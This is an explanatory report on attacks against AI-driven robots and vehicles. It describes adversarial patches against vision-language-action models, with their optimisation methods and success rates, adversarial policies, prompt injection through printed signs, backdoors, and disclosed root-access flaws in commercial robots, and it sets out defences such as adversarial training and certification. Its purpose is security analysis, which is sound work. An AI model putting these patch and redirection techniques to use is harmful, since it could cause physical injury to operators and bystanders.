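# Attacks on AI agents in cyber-physical-human systems: false inputs, changed goals and physical consequences

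## What is an AI agent in a cyber-physical-human system, and where can it be attacked?

In a cyber-physical-human system, computers sense and control a physical process, and people take part as operators, users or bystanders. Examples include power grids, factory lines, delivery drones and cars with automated driving. The older and more common term, cyber-physical system, leaves people out of the name. In all of these systems, the software has to keep up with the physical process. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a correct estimate can be useless for control if it comes too late.

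People have several roles in these systems. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) lists users, operators, security analysts and administrators, and *Empowering cyberphysical systems of systems with intelligence* (2021) separates systems that a person controls directly from systems that monitor the person. A bystander, such as someone walking down a warehouse aisle, can be harmed despite having no part in running the machine.

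In this setting, an agent is software that observes, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out with physical effects. Many cyber-physical systems contain no agent in any meaningful sense. A fixed rule that opens a valve at a set pressure, for example, involves no planning. *Physical AI* treats the difference between such systems and agents as one of degree. An agent also doesn't need a single body. Software that estimates traffic, retimes a city's signals and then measures the result would count, although its detectors and lights are at junctions all over the city.

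### One turn of the control cycle

One example is a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse. It has a front camera and receives orders as text, such as "Take pallet 14 to bay 3". Its software picks a speed and sends it to a controller, a fast, simple program that turns this target into commands for the motor and brakes. One operator watches on a screen and can stop the vehicle.

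A cycle begins with a camera frame. Perception software turns the pixels into a description of the scene, such as a rack on the left, a person eight metres ahead and clear floor between. The vehicle combines this with its map and wheel readings to estimate where everything is, including itself. Planning software compares the estimate with the order and picks the next step, such as continuing down the aisle but slowing to one metre per second. The controller compares that target speed with the measured speed of the wheels and adjusts the motor current, many times a second. The vehicle moves, the camera's view changes, and the next cycle begins with a new frame.

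Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the same cycle as a chain for robots that run on foundation models, meaning large models trained on broad data:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, mₜ is the history and stored memory, and oₜ is the raw observation at time t. The agent uses these to form a world state sₜ, an internal reasoning state hₜ, a plan pₜ and an action aₜ. The action changes the robot's state r and then the state of its surroundings x, which produces the next observation.

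At each arrow, one part of the system relies on another part's output, usually without checking it. Liu and colleagues call such a point a trust boundary, and they classify an attack by the earliest boundary that the attacker corrupts directly. They count everything that goes wrong after that as propagation. A false order that leads to a dangerous motor command is therefore an attack on the order channel, even though the damage happens at the wheels. Their survey lists twelve entry points. The table below shows roughly how these apply to the warehouse vehicle, with reasoning and planning merged into one row.

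| Place of entry | On the warehouse vehicle | What an attacker would alter |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training data | The detector or planner, before installation | Training examples, model weights, bought-in components |
| Order channel | The operator's written orders | The task itself |
| Memory and reference material | Notes from past trips, site rules | Entries that later plans rely on |
| Objects in the scene | Signs, labels, screens | Real text, which the camera reads correctly |
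| Sensor signal | Camera frames, wheel-speed readings | Pixels, light or reported values |
| World state | Position on the map, list of obstacles | The record, after correct sensing |
| Reasoning and plan | Choice of route and order of steps | The intermediate steps or the plan |
| Action interface | The message that carries the speed setting | Its value, or the command it calls |
| Computer and network | Operating system, radio links, cloud services | Messages, credentials or the whole machine |
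| Other vehicles | Shared reports of blocked aisles | The claims one vehicle passes to another |
| Execution | Controller settings, brakes, stop function | The movement itself, or the ability to stop |

None of the twelve is the human operator. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) include the operator's interface among the surfaces that need protection, and warn that synthetic voices or video could persuade an operator to authorise an unsafe action. Attacks through this interface are a particular problem because the operator is also a safeguard against the other attacks.

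How much protection a human operator provides depends on whether the operator or the system makes the final decision. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes factories in which the system recommends and the operator keeps the authority to evaluate and execute. The warehouse operator has less authority, because the vehicle acts and the operator may interrupt it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 3. Software only recommends at Level 0, works as a copilot at Level 1, needs approval at critical points at Level 2, and acts end to end with little or no human intervention at Level 3. The warehouse vehicle would be at Level 2 if it needed permission to enter an aisle with people in it and close to Level 3 if it did not, and both levels could apply to the same software.

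Researchers have studied some of these entrances far more than others. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 concern sensors and perception and 29 concern the action interface (one study can count under several headings). Four deal directly with the world state and two with memory and context. Liu and colleagues warn that these are only counts of papers. An entrance that few researchers have studied may be just as easy to exploit.

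### How the designs differ

Builders could make the warehouse vehicle in at least four ways, and the choice decides which rows of the table matter most.

In the traditional design, each step has its own program. A detector finds people and racks, another program works out the vehicle's position, a planner searches for a route and the controller follows it. The order would probably arrive as two numbers, one for the pallet and one for the bay, so an attacker could not put persuasive text in it. Engineers can log what each program passes to the next and check these values against each other, for instance by comparing the position from the camera with the distance the wheels have travelled. To redirect such a vehicle, an attacker generally has to corrupt a particular quantity, such as the location of an obstacle, so that a correctly working planner chooses the wrong route.

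Reinforcement learning replaces some of those programs with a trained policy, a network that maps observations to actions. The network learns by trial and error, often in simulation, to choose the actions that earn a high numerical reward. *Physical AI* gives the example of a policy that controls the magnetic fields holding hot plasma in the TCV tokamak, a fusion experiment. If such a policy takes in only measurements, an attacker can't manipulate it through text, which leaves the observations, the reward and the training experience as targets. Engineers also have no plan to read, because the network outputs only numbers.

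In a third design, a language model does the planning. Given the order "Take pallet 14 to bay 3", it breaks the task into steps and calls ready-made skills, such as driving to a point or lifting a load, which conventional controllers then execute. Some vehicles and robots use a vision-language model for this, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Liu and colleagues see a security advantage in this design because the plan exists in readable form before anything moves, so a separate program can inspect it. But if the rest of the vehicle executes the plan without checking it, the planner becomes a single point of failure for false orders, false positions and misread images. Signs, retrieved documents and the output of other software may also reach the model as text, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the agent treats text or speech from an unauthorised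 source as an instruction.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements directly, again without a readable plan. RT-2, an early example from 2023, was trained on images, text and robot demonstrations. In the chain above, the world state, the reasoning and the plan may then exist only as patterns inside one network. A filter that searches for dangerous sentences then has no written plan to search, and an altered image can change the robot's movement without passing through any step that a person could audit.

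Real machines mix these designs. A language-model planner may sit on top of a learned policy, with an ordinary controller underneath. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, concludes that each added capability brings added vulnerabilities. A face-recognition gate can be attacked only through what its camera sees. A museum guide robot adds conversation, a self-driving car adds route planning, and an agent with memory and tools has the most entry points. The rule is hard to dispute as a count of entry points, but it doesn't show how easily each one can be attacked. Some added capabilities, such as a second sensor that cross-checks the camera, also make an attack harder.

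### What a threat model has to state

Whether the warehouse vehicle is secure depends on who might attack it, so any assessment needs a threat model. Shahriar and colleagues define this as a description of the attackers, their aims, their access and what the system accepts without checking. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a machine that moves in public view, it helps to list separately what the attacker can observe.

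The terms white-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its weights, and can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and must try inputs and observe the results. Many cases fall between the two, such as an attacker who knows which skills a robot has but not the weights of the network that selects them. White-box experiments are useful for finding how bad an attack could be, but their success rates do not show whether a visitor to the warehouse could repeat it.

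A black-box attacker learns quickly from a chatbot because it returns a full answer to every attempt. An attacker standing in the warehouse aisle sees only whether the vehicle brakes, swerves or carries on, and each attempt takes a real run, in changing light, with an operator watching. An insider who can also read the vehicle's internal messages sees the exact speed setting and learns much more from each run.

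Attackers vary just as widely in what they can change. A visitor might put up a printed sheet, a supplier might tamper with training data, and a contractor with network credentials might send their own messages. Liu and colleagues put the last kind in a separate category, the system-level attacker, who reaches the robot's internal messages, network links or cloud accounts. If an agent has memory and tools, attackers can do more, such as write an entry that the agent will later retrieve. Physical distance also matters, though less for ordinary software flaws than one might guess. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software in December 2026. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that 897 of the 1,134 records assessed describe weaknesses that can be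 exploited over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe weaknesses that require someone to touch the hardware.

Then there is the aim. Disruption makes the agent fail at its task: the vehicle stops in the aisle, or loses its way to bay 3. Redirection makes it carry out a task that the attacker chose, such as delivering pallet 14 to a different bay where an accomplice waits. NIST has a similar pair of terms, availability breakdown and integrity violation, but they do not line up exactly. If a false image makes the vehicle hit a rack, NIST would file this under integrity, because the model gave a wrong output of the attacker's making. The warehouse manager would call it disruption. (NIST's remaining category, privacy compromise, covers attackers who want information and may leave the vehicle's movements alone.)

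How to read an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker got what they wanted, also depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose the aim is to make a vehicle miss its bay, and it misses in 10 of 100 ordinary runs and 40 of 100 runs under attack. The attack then accounts for about 30 of the 40 failures. Redirection to one particular wrong bay would almost never happen by accident, so even a low rate would be evidence that the attack had an effect. For attacks through language, Liu and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold: the model accepts the hostile order, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the machine can physically carry out the plan. Experimenters who count every order the model fails to refuse as a success have tested only the first condition. The attack may still fail because the object is out of reach or a collision limit stops the machine.

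### Deceived perception, changed goals and captured computers

The warehouse vehicle example shows how three kinds of attack differ, though news reports tend to call them all "hacking the robot".

When an attacker deceives an agent's perception, the agent has the correct order but false information about its surroundings. For example, the attacker might attach an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a vision model err, to a pallet in the aisle. The detector's output then shows clear floor, and the planner sends the vehicle into the pallet on its way to bay 3.

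Goal manipulation changes what the agent tries to achieve, and it can work even when the agent perceives its surroundings accurately. For example, someone hangs up a sign that tells vehicles to unload at bay 7. A vehicle's camera and text recognition read the sign correctly, but its language-model planner treats the sign as an order. Better vision would not help. Liu and colleagues argue that the defence has to address which sources have the authority to set or change the task. A backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted in a model and that appears only on a chosen signal, can also change the goal from inside the model.

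An attacker who controls the computer's operating system can send a speed setting directly to the controller, regardless of what the camera shows or what the model would have chosen. For this reason, NIST leaves attacks on the computing platform out of its taxonomy of machine-learning attacks and assigns them to conventional cybersecurity. The remedies are also conventional, such as authentication, software updates and separate networks.

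On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect robots from the Chinese company Unitree to Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), reported that an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access, the highest level of control over the robot's computer. The flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, which share firmware, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The attack did not rely on deceiving the robot's cameras or a language model. The public demonstration only restarted a robot, but the researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others within range without human involvement. They had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July.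 On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

A year later, in August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more routes to root access on the same company's G1 EDU robot, one of them starting over Bluetooth. The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that both led to the computer that controls the robot's locomotion. Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room, so it is unknown how this would work in a large fleet. Unitree had already closed a gap in its cloud service that the Bluetooth route relied on. On 1 September it released new firmware that, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., blocks the attack chain, although Laflamme had not checked it.

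An attacker who captures a computer can also shut out the supervisor. The same article describes a flaw in the controller app of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. An attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator and prevent them from taking back control. Spain's cyber security agency, INCIBE, had no fix to report.

The categories can overlap. An attacker might forge the vehicle's stored position without touching the camera or the order, so that a planner still aiming for bay 3 drives to bay 7. To the operator this looks like a changed goal, but only the position data has changed. In a vision-language-action model, where one network both perceives and acts, an altered image may shift the movement without any identifiable error about the scene. Capture can also help with the other attacks, because an intruder with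 root access may be able to copy a model stored on the vehicle and study it as a white box. Investigators can't identify the cause from the damage alone, because a vehicle that hits a rack leaves much the same dent whether the cause was a patch, a forged position or accidentally poor lighting. They need records from each step of the cycle to tell which one failed first.

### Deadlines, inertia and actions that cannot be undone

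Many of these weaknesses also exist in an AI office assistant that reads email and edits documents. Connecting an agent to a physical process changes what an attack can do and which defences are suitable.

Time is the tightest constraint. *Physical AI* describes a hierarchy in which task allocation takes minutes or hours, policies work in seconds and motor commands follow in milliseconds. A defence has to be fast enough for the level it protects. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a power grid's protection relay, which runs on a 4-millisecond cycle. One method for exposing faked recordings checks them for the hum of the mains supply and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, during which the relay completes 3,750 to 5,000 cycles. The method may still work for authenticating an operator's spoken command, which can wait, but it is too slow for the relay's own loop. Individual motor commands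 also follow too quickly for an operator to review them.

Inertia delays the effect of a correct decision. A vehicle at speed v that begins to brake after a delay t, with deceleration a, travels vt + v²/(2a) before it stops. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres once the brakes are on. A deception that delays braking by half a second adds another metre, which may be all the clearance the vehicle had. Inertia can also work against the attacker. At 30 frames a second, a single false camera frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, in which the vehicle travels less than 7 centimetres. The attacker therefore usually has to keep the deception going over many frames while distance, angle and light change. Once a wrong movement is under way, however, the error can grow, because the vehicle has turned, the camera faces a different scene, and the next decision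 starts from a worse position.

Physical actions also have no undo command. Some harms in office software are irreversible too, such as a leaked file, but an administrator can often restore a damaged database from last night's backup. *Physical AI* contrasts such saved states with a spilled chemical or a broken component, where repair may take substantial work or be impossible. An injury to a person is among the hardest of these harms to reverse.

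This affects the usual response to an intrusion, which is to disconnect the machine and investigate. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), equipment that acts on its physical surroundings has its own performance, reliability and safety requirements. Hatami and colleagues add that a security mechanism must not interfere with control of the process. The warehouse vehicle can brake and stop safely if nothing is close behind it, but if an operator cuts a drone's power in flight, it falls on whatever is below.

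## How do adversarial examples make an agent see or do the wrong thing?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. An altered image often looks ordinary to a person. Researchers first studied the problem in classifiers, which assign a label such as "stop sign" to an image, and later found it in models that turn camera images directly into robot movements. In the warehouse, an attacker using adversarial examples changes only what the vehicle's camera records and leaves its orders and software alone.

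### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose the vehicle's detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds the products into a score w·x, and reports an obstacle if the score is above zero. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε lowers the score most by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the largest possible shift is

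ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels, an average |w| of 0.01 and an ε of 0.02, the detector's score shifts by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which few people would notice. But it is enough to lower a score of +1 to −1, so the detector no longer reports the obstacle.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each input stays the same size. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the change per pixel that exactly reverses a score is 2|w·x| divided by the sum of the |w|. For a score of 1 in the example above, that is 0.02. With a camera that has more pixels, an even smaller change per pixel would be enough,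 if the weights stayed the same size.

Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, the score typically moves by only about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. A detector can therefore work for years despite dust and grainy images and still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger.

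Researchers disagree about how well the linear explanation fits deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for many small input changes to add up to a large effect. Changes calculated on that assumption made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even close to the original image, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. Another explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks learn faint patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that people don't see or use. An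 attacker can then change those patterns without changing anything a person would look at. The linear explanation is still a good guide to why small changes can have a large effect on a model with many inputs.

### From an altered file to a printed patch

The general attack is an optimisation problem. Let f be the model, y the correct answer, and L the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from correct. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

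maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel

An adversarial example adds a small change δ to an input x so that the model f gives a wrong answer. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer chooses δ to maximise the loss L(f(x + δ), y), where y is the correct answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer y* instead minimises L(f(x + δ), y*). An attacker without access to the model's weights can estimate the effect of each pixel from repeated queries, or compute δ on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. It often does, because models with different designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes on such inputs.

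All this assumes that the attacker can edit the image inside the computer. A visitor to the warehouse can't do that, but can tape a printed sheet to a pallet. The sheet can carry any pattern but fills only a small part of the frame, so the limit is on the area changed rather than on the change to each pixel. But the view changes as the vehicle approaches, and a pattern calculated for one view often stops working after a slight rotation.

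Athalye and colleagues answered this in 2018 with expectation over transformation. Instead of one image, the attacker uses an average over many scenes x and viewing conditions T, such as distance, angle and light:

maximise over p the average of L(f(A(x, p, T)), y)

Here A(x, p, T) is the scene with the patch p drawn in as it would look under conditions T. The resulting pattern is rarely the best for any single view, but it works in many. Athalye and colleagues used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost any angle. The average covers only the conditions the attacker included, so the patch may still fail if the camera has an unexpected lens or the patch is half hidden.

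In the best-known physical example, also from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier read it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The classifier was a research model that worked on cropped pictures of signs and did not control the car. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, reports that later work extended such attacks to object detectors, including attacks that make a detector miss a stop sign. Li and colleagues' review lists other carriers for adversarial patterns, including printed clothing, textures projected onto signs, and patches disguised as road stains.

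An adversarial patch is more useful than removing a stop sign when an attacker wants the scene to look normal to people or wants a particular wrong output. If the attacker only wants a car to miss the sign, they can simply remove it, as Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out.

### When the target is a policy

A classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next image. A robot's mistake does. Wang, Han and colleagues describe the loop with two equations in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). Writing g for the physics of the robot and its surroundings, they are

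aₜ = f(xₜ, l) and sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ)

At each step, the policy turns the camera image and the instruction into an action, which changes the state of the world. An adversarial patch that alters the first action therefore also alters the second image, and may move the robot arm to a position that the policy's training data never covered. The attacker's loss function has to measure how far the whole run departs from its normal course.

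This feedback can also help the robot. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt because the arm had time to correct small deviations. Errors built up more in long tasks, where many attacked runs timed out.

Feedback causes the attacker most trouble in redirection, where altered images make a robot do the attacker's task while it still has its original instruction. If the attacker records the robot doing that task and then searches for an image change that reproduces the recorded actions, the attacked robot soon leaves the recorded path, and the actions no longer suit its position. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by repeatedly running the attacked robot and recalculating the desired actions from the states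 it reached. They had white-box access and tested five models in LIBERO, a widely used simulator of household tasks for a robot arm.

When attackers could make faint changes to the whole image, the robot completed the attacker's task in 75.9% of runs in new room layouts, compared with 43.2% for the approach based on recordings. Random noise of the same strength never produced the attacker's task in those layouts, so almost none of the effect was accidental. With patches, the gain over the recording-based approach was much smaller, from 46.2% to 50.6%. Some of the attacks also depended on the operator's exact words. In a different simulator, paraphrasing the instruction cut the success rate of the strongest patch attack from 72.8% to 19.6% in the layouts used to make it.

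For this reason, a vision model's accuracy on single frames is a poor measure of a robot's security. *From bits to atoms* recommends checking whether perception errors lead to unsafe plans or physical actions.

### When another agent's behaviour is the attack

An adversarial policy makes a target agent fail through the behaviour of another agent. The attacker doesn't need to alter an image, and the target's sensors record the other agent's behaviour accurately.

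Gleave and colleagues showed in 2020 that an opponent's behaviour can make an agent fail, using simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers kept the runner's trained policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it. The blocker could move only its own body and could not tamper with the runner's observations. It learned to collapse on the ground and move its limbs in odd ways, and the runner often fell over without being touched. To check the cause, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed value. The runner then did worse against normal opponents but much better against this one, which showed that seeing the strange behaviour had caused the falls.

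A very strong policy can have the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a later study that Gleave worked on, describes an adversarial policy that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudged.

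In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a person or a second vehicle moving in a pattern the first vehicle rarely met in training. A filter for altered pixels would miss this attack because no pixels are altered. However, the attacker needs a lot of practice against the target (millions of steps for the humanoids), and both demonstrations took place entirely in software. Anyone who obtains a copy of a vehicle's policy and a good simulator could practice in private.

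### Printed patches in front of real arms

Vision-language-action models have been the main target of patch research since 2025, partly because models such as OpenVLA are free to download. In the clearest hardware test, Wang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-7B on an industrial arm with an overhead camera and mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, facing the camera. The attacker in their scenario could not change the model or send commands to the arm, but did use internal information from the model and the opening frames of a run, so the attack falls between white-box and black-box.

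The robot arm attempted two tasks, each 50 times with the adversarial patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. But the researchers did not repeat the trials with a harmless printed sheet, so some of the drop could come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

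*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large that part might be. It presents DURA, an attack that uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. In the LIBERO simulator, OpenVLA-7B failed 23.5% of its runs with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, an increase of 16 percentage points. If any printed sheet reduced the real arm's performance by a similar amount, the adversarial pattern would still account for most of its drops of 60 and 50 points.

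In the black-box version of DURA, the attacker submits images and instructions to the model and sees only the actions it predicts. The robot failed 86.0% of its runs with what the researchers call "simulated" patches and 79.3% with "physical" ones. Both figures come from the simulator, and the "physical" patches were made with a version of the model trained on recordings of real robots. The failure rates were about 46 and 40 percentage points higher than with a harmless patch. The attack also steered the robot toward the attacker's chosen action, such as standing still, which it carried out in 67.3% of its steps, compared with 25.0% without a patch.

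Han and colleagues' black-box attack uses 204,800 queries by default to make one patch. At one answer per second, that would take more than two days without a break, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the model or unrestricted access to it. They also printed a patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, but they published pictures of the sequence and no success rate.

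Making a physical robot arm do a different task is harder. Ye and colleagues told a small arm to pick up a toy bee and fixed a printed patch to the wall. In 8 of 15 trials, the arm instead picked up a watch, the attacker's target. Without a patch it picked up the bee every time, so the patch did have an effect. The older method based on recordings succeeded in 4 of 15 trials, but with so few trials the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

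### Why success in simulation may not carry over

Several things change at once when a patch made in simulation is used on a real robot. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, the camera adds its own blur and exposure, and paper bends and reflects light. The robot probably also runs a different model from the attacker's copy, because owners often retrain a general model on recordings from their own robot arm. Few experiments separate the effects of these changes.

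The best-measured effect is that of using a patch on a different model from the one it was made on. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made patches on versions of OpenVLA-7B and tested them on a related, retrained model without using any information about it. That model normally succeeded in 98.25% of its simulated tasks. A patch made on a simulation-trained model cut this to 5.75%, but one made on a model trained with real-robot recordings cut it only to 40.25%. Both patches were tested in simulation, so printing and lighting can't explain the gap. The weaker patch was moved from a model trained on real data to a simulated test, whereas an attacker with a simulator would face the reverse. The result still shows how much a change of training data can weaken a patch.

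Patches can transfer between related models because those models represent images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's internal image features from those of another. A patch that changes the shared features therefore affects both models. Some change of this kind is enough to disrupt a robot, but redirecting it requires the right sequence of movements, and redirection attacks transferred poorly. When Ye and colleagues tried their patches on a variant of the target model, the robot did the attacker's task in at most 12% of runs.

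Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested the same attacks on several models. One patch attack caused failure in every simulated run of OpenVLA but in only 24.75% of runs of another model, π0-fast. They suspected that the difference came from how each model encodes movements as tokens, the units it outputs. They then printed the patch and placed it in front of a real arm running π0-fast, which failed 42.5% of its trials. This figure is hard to interpret because they do not report how often the arm failed without the patch. A related version of the model, which they had trained to contain a backdoor, failed 40% of the time on the same arm when no trigger was present, so the patch may have added very little to the failure rate.

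Nine months after the earlier attack scored low on π0-fast, DURA made the same type of model fail every run in simulation with only black-box access, compared with 20.8% of runs for a harmless patch. The earlier score was low at least partly because the attack suited OpenVLA better, so it doesn't show that π0-fast is safe.

### Patches tied to one object

Most of these patches disrupt the whole task. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead aimed to choose which object the robot would mishandle. They designed a 25-centimetre-wide square patch to lie under an object the robot has to move, accounting for perspective, for the object covering part of the patch, and for two cameras seeing it at once. They made the patch using one model, FastWAM, and tested it on four others without further adjustment.

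The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks that each robot completed, for one of their two patches.

| Model | No patch | Random pattern under the object | Adversarial patch under the object | Same adversarial patch in the centre of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 35.25 | 77.75 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 41.75 | 80.25 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 41.25 | 76.75 |
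| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 49.25 | 75.25 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 24.25 | 50.00 |

Both the pattern and its position matter. A random pattern in the same place did much less damage, and so did the adversarial pattern when placed elsewhere on the table. The random-pattern control is needed because a random pattern alone lowered FastWAM's score by 33 points.

In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers then shifted the patch from under one object to under the other. Only 10 of 300 runs succeeded. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot still correctly handled the object that no longer had the patch under it. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the printed patch, without computing a new one. This attack falls between disruption and redirection, because the attacker chooses what goes wrong but not what the robot does instead. Testing a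 random patch in the same way would strengthen the evidence for selectivity, because a robot that handles the objects in order might also fail at the later one for more general reasons. The team reports that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main results all come from simulation.

### Adversarial training

Simple filters do little against these patches. When Wang and colleagues blurred or compressed the camera images before the model processed them, the average failure rate in simulation fell only from 81.0% to about 80%. This is unsurprising, since a pattern that has to work from different angles and in different light cannot depend on very fine detail.

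Adversarial training changes the model itself. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, the developer looks for the model settings θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

At each step, adversarial training attacks the current model and then teaches it the correct answers for the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an early version on handwritten digits. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on normal digits improved slightly. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as expected, because the effects of random changes to pixels tend to cancel out. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so low confidence would not have served as a warning.

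The method does not guarantee protection, because the program can only approximate the inner maximum and a stronger search may find a change that it missed. The protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training, so a model trained on faint changes over the whole image may not resist a bright patch in one corner. KataGo's developers trained it against the adversarial policy described above, but researchers later found new policies that beat it.

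Adversarial training is also hard to use for robots because every training step includes an attack, which multiplies the computing needed. It often lowers performance on ordinary inputs too. Lu and colleagues call it practically prohibitive for large robot models, because it would also need huge amounts of interaction data. Some researchers therefore adjust an existing model instead of training one from scratch. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes this as a defence against patches that capture a robot model's attention.

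### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's output for a given input. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the limit.

One widely used method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original can shift the votes only so far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label would receive a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change of length less than

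R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here means the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Because the system estimates p from a finite number of copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability and not with complete certainty.

These limits are small compared with the changes made by real patches. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against changes of length up to 0.5. Even the faint change in the linear example above, 0.02 on each of 10,000 pixels, has a length of 2. A patch that covers 5% of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and changes each value there by 0.5 has a length of about 43.

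Certificates designed for patches rely on the limit on the patch's area instead. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the model gives the same correct answer under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final result. The method certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. A patch of that size is near the lower end of what attackers need. Han and colleagues found that, with white-box access, a patch covering 2% of the robot's view caused 77% of runs to fail, and one covering 5% caused 99% to fail.

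Labels are also easier to certify than movements. Masks and votes work well when the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, but two slightly different arm movements may both be fine, and the many extra runs of the model may be too slow for a control loop. A guarantee for one frame doesn't cover a whole run, because the robot's earlier movements affect what it sees next. Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended smoothing to policies in 2022 and proved a lower bound on the total reward over a run, which holds if the attacker's combined changes to all the observations stay within a limit. They tested it on simple tasks such as balancing a pole and playing Pong. A patch that stays in view uses up that limit frame by frame, and a run with a high total reward can still include a collision if the reward function gives collisions little weight.

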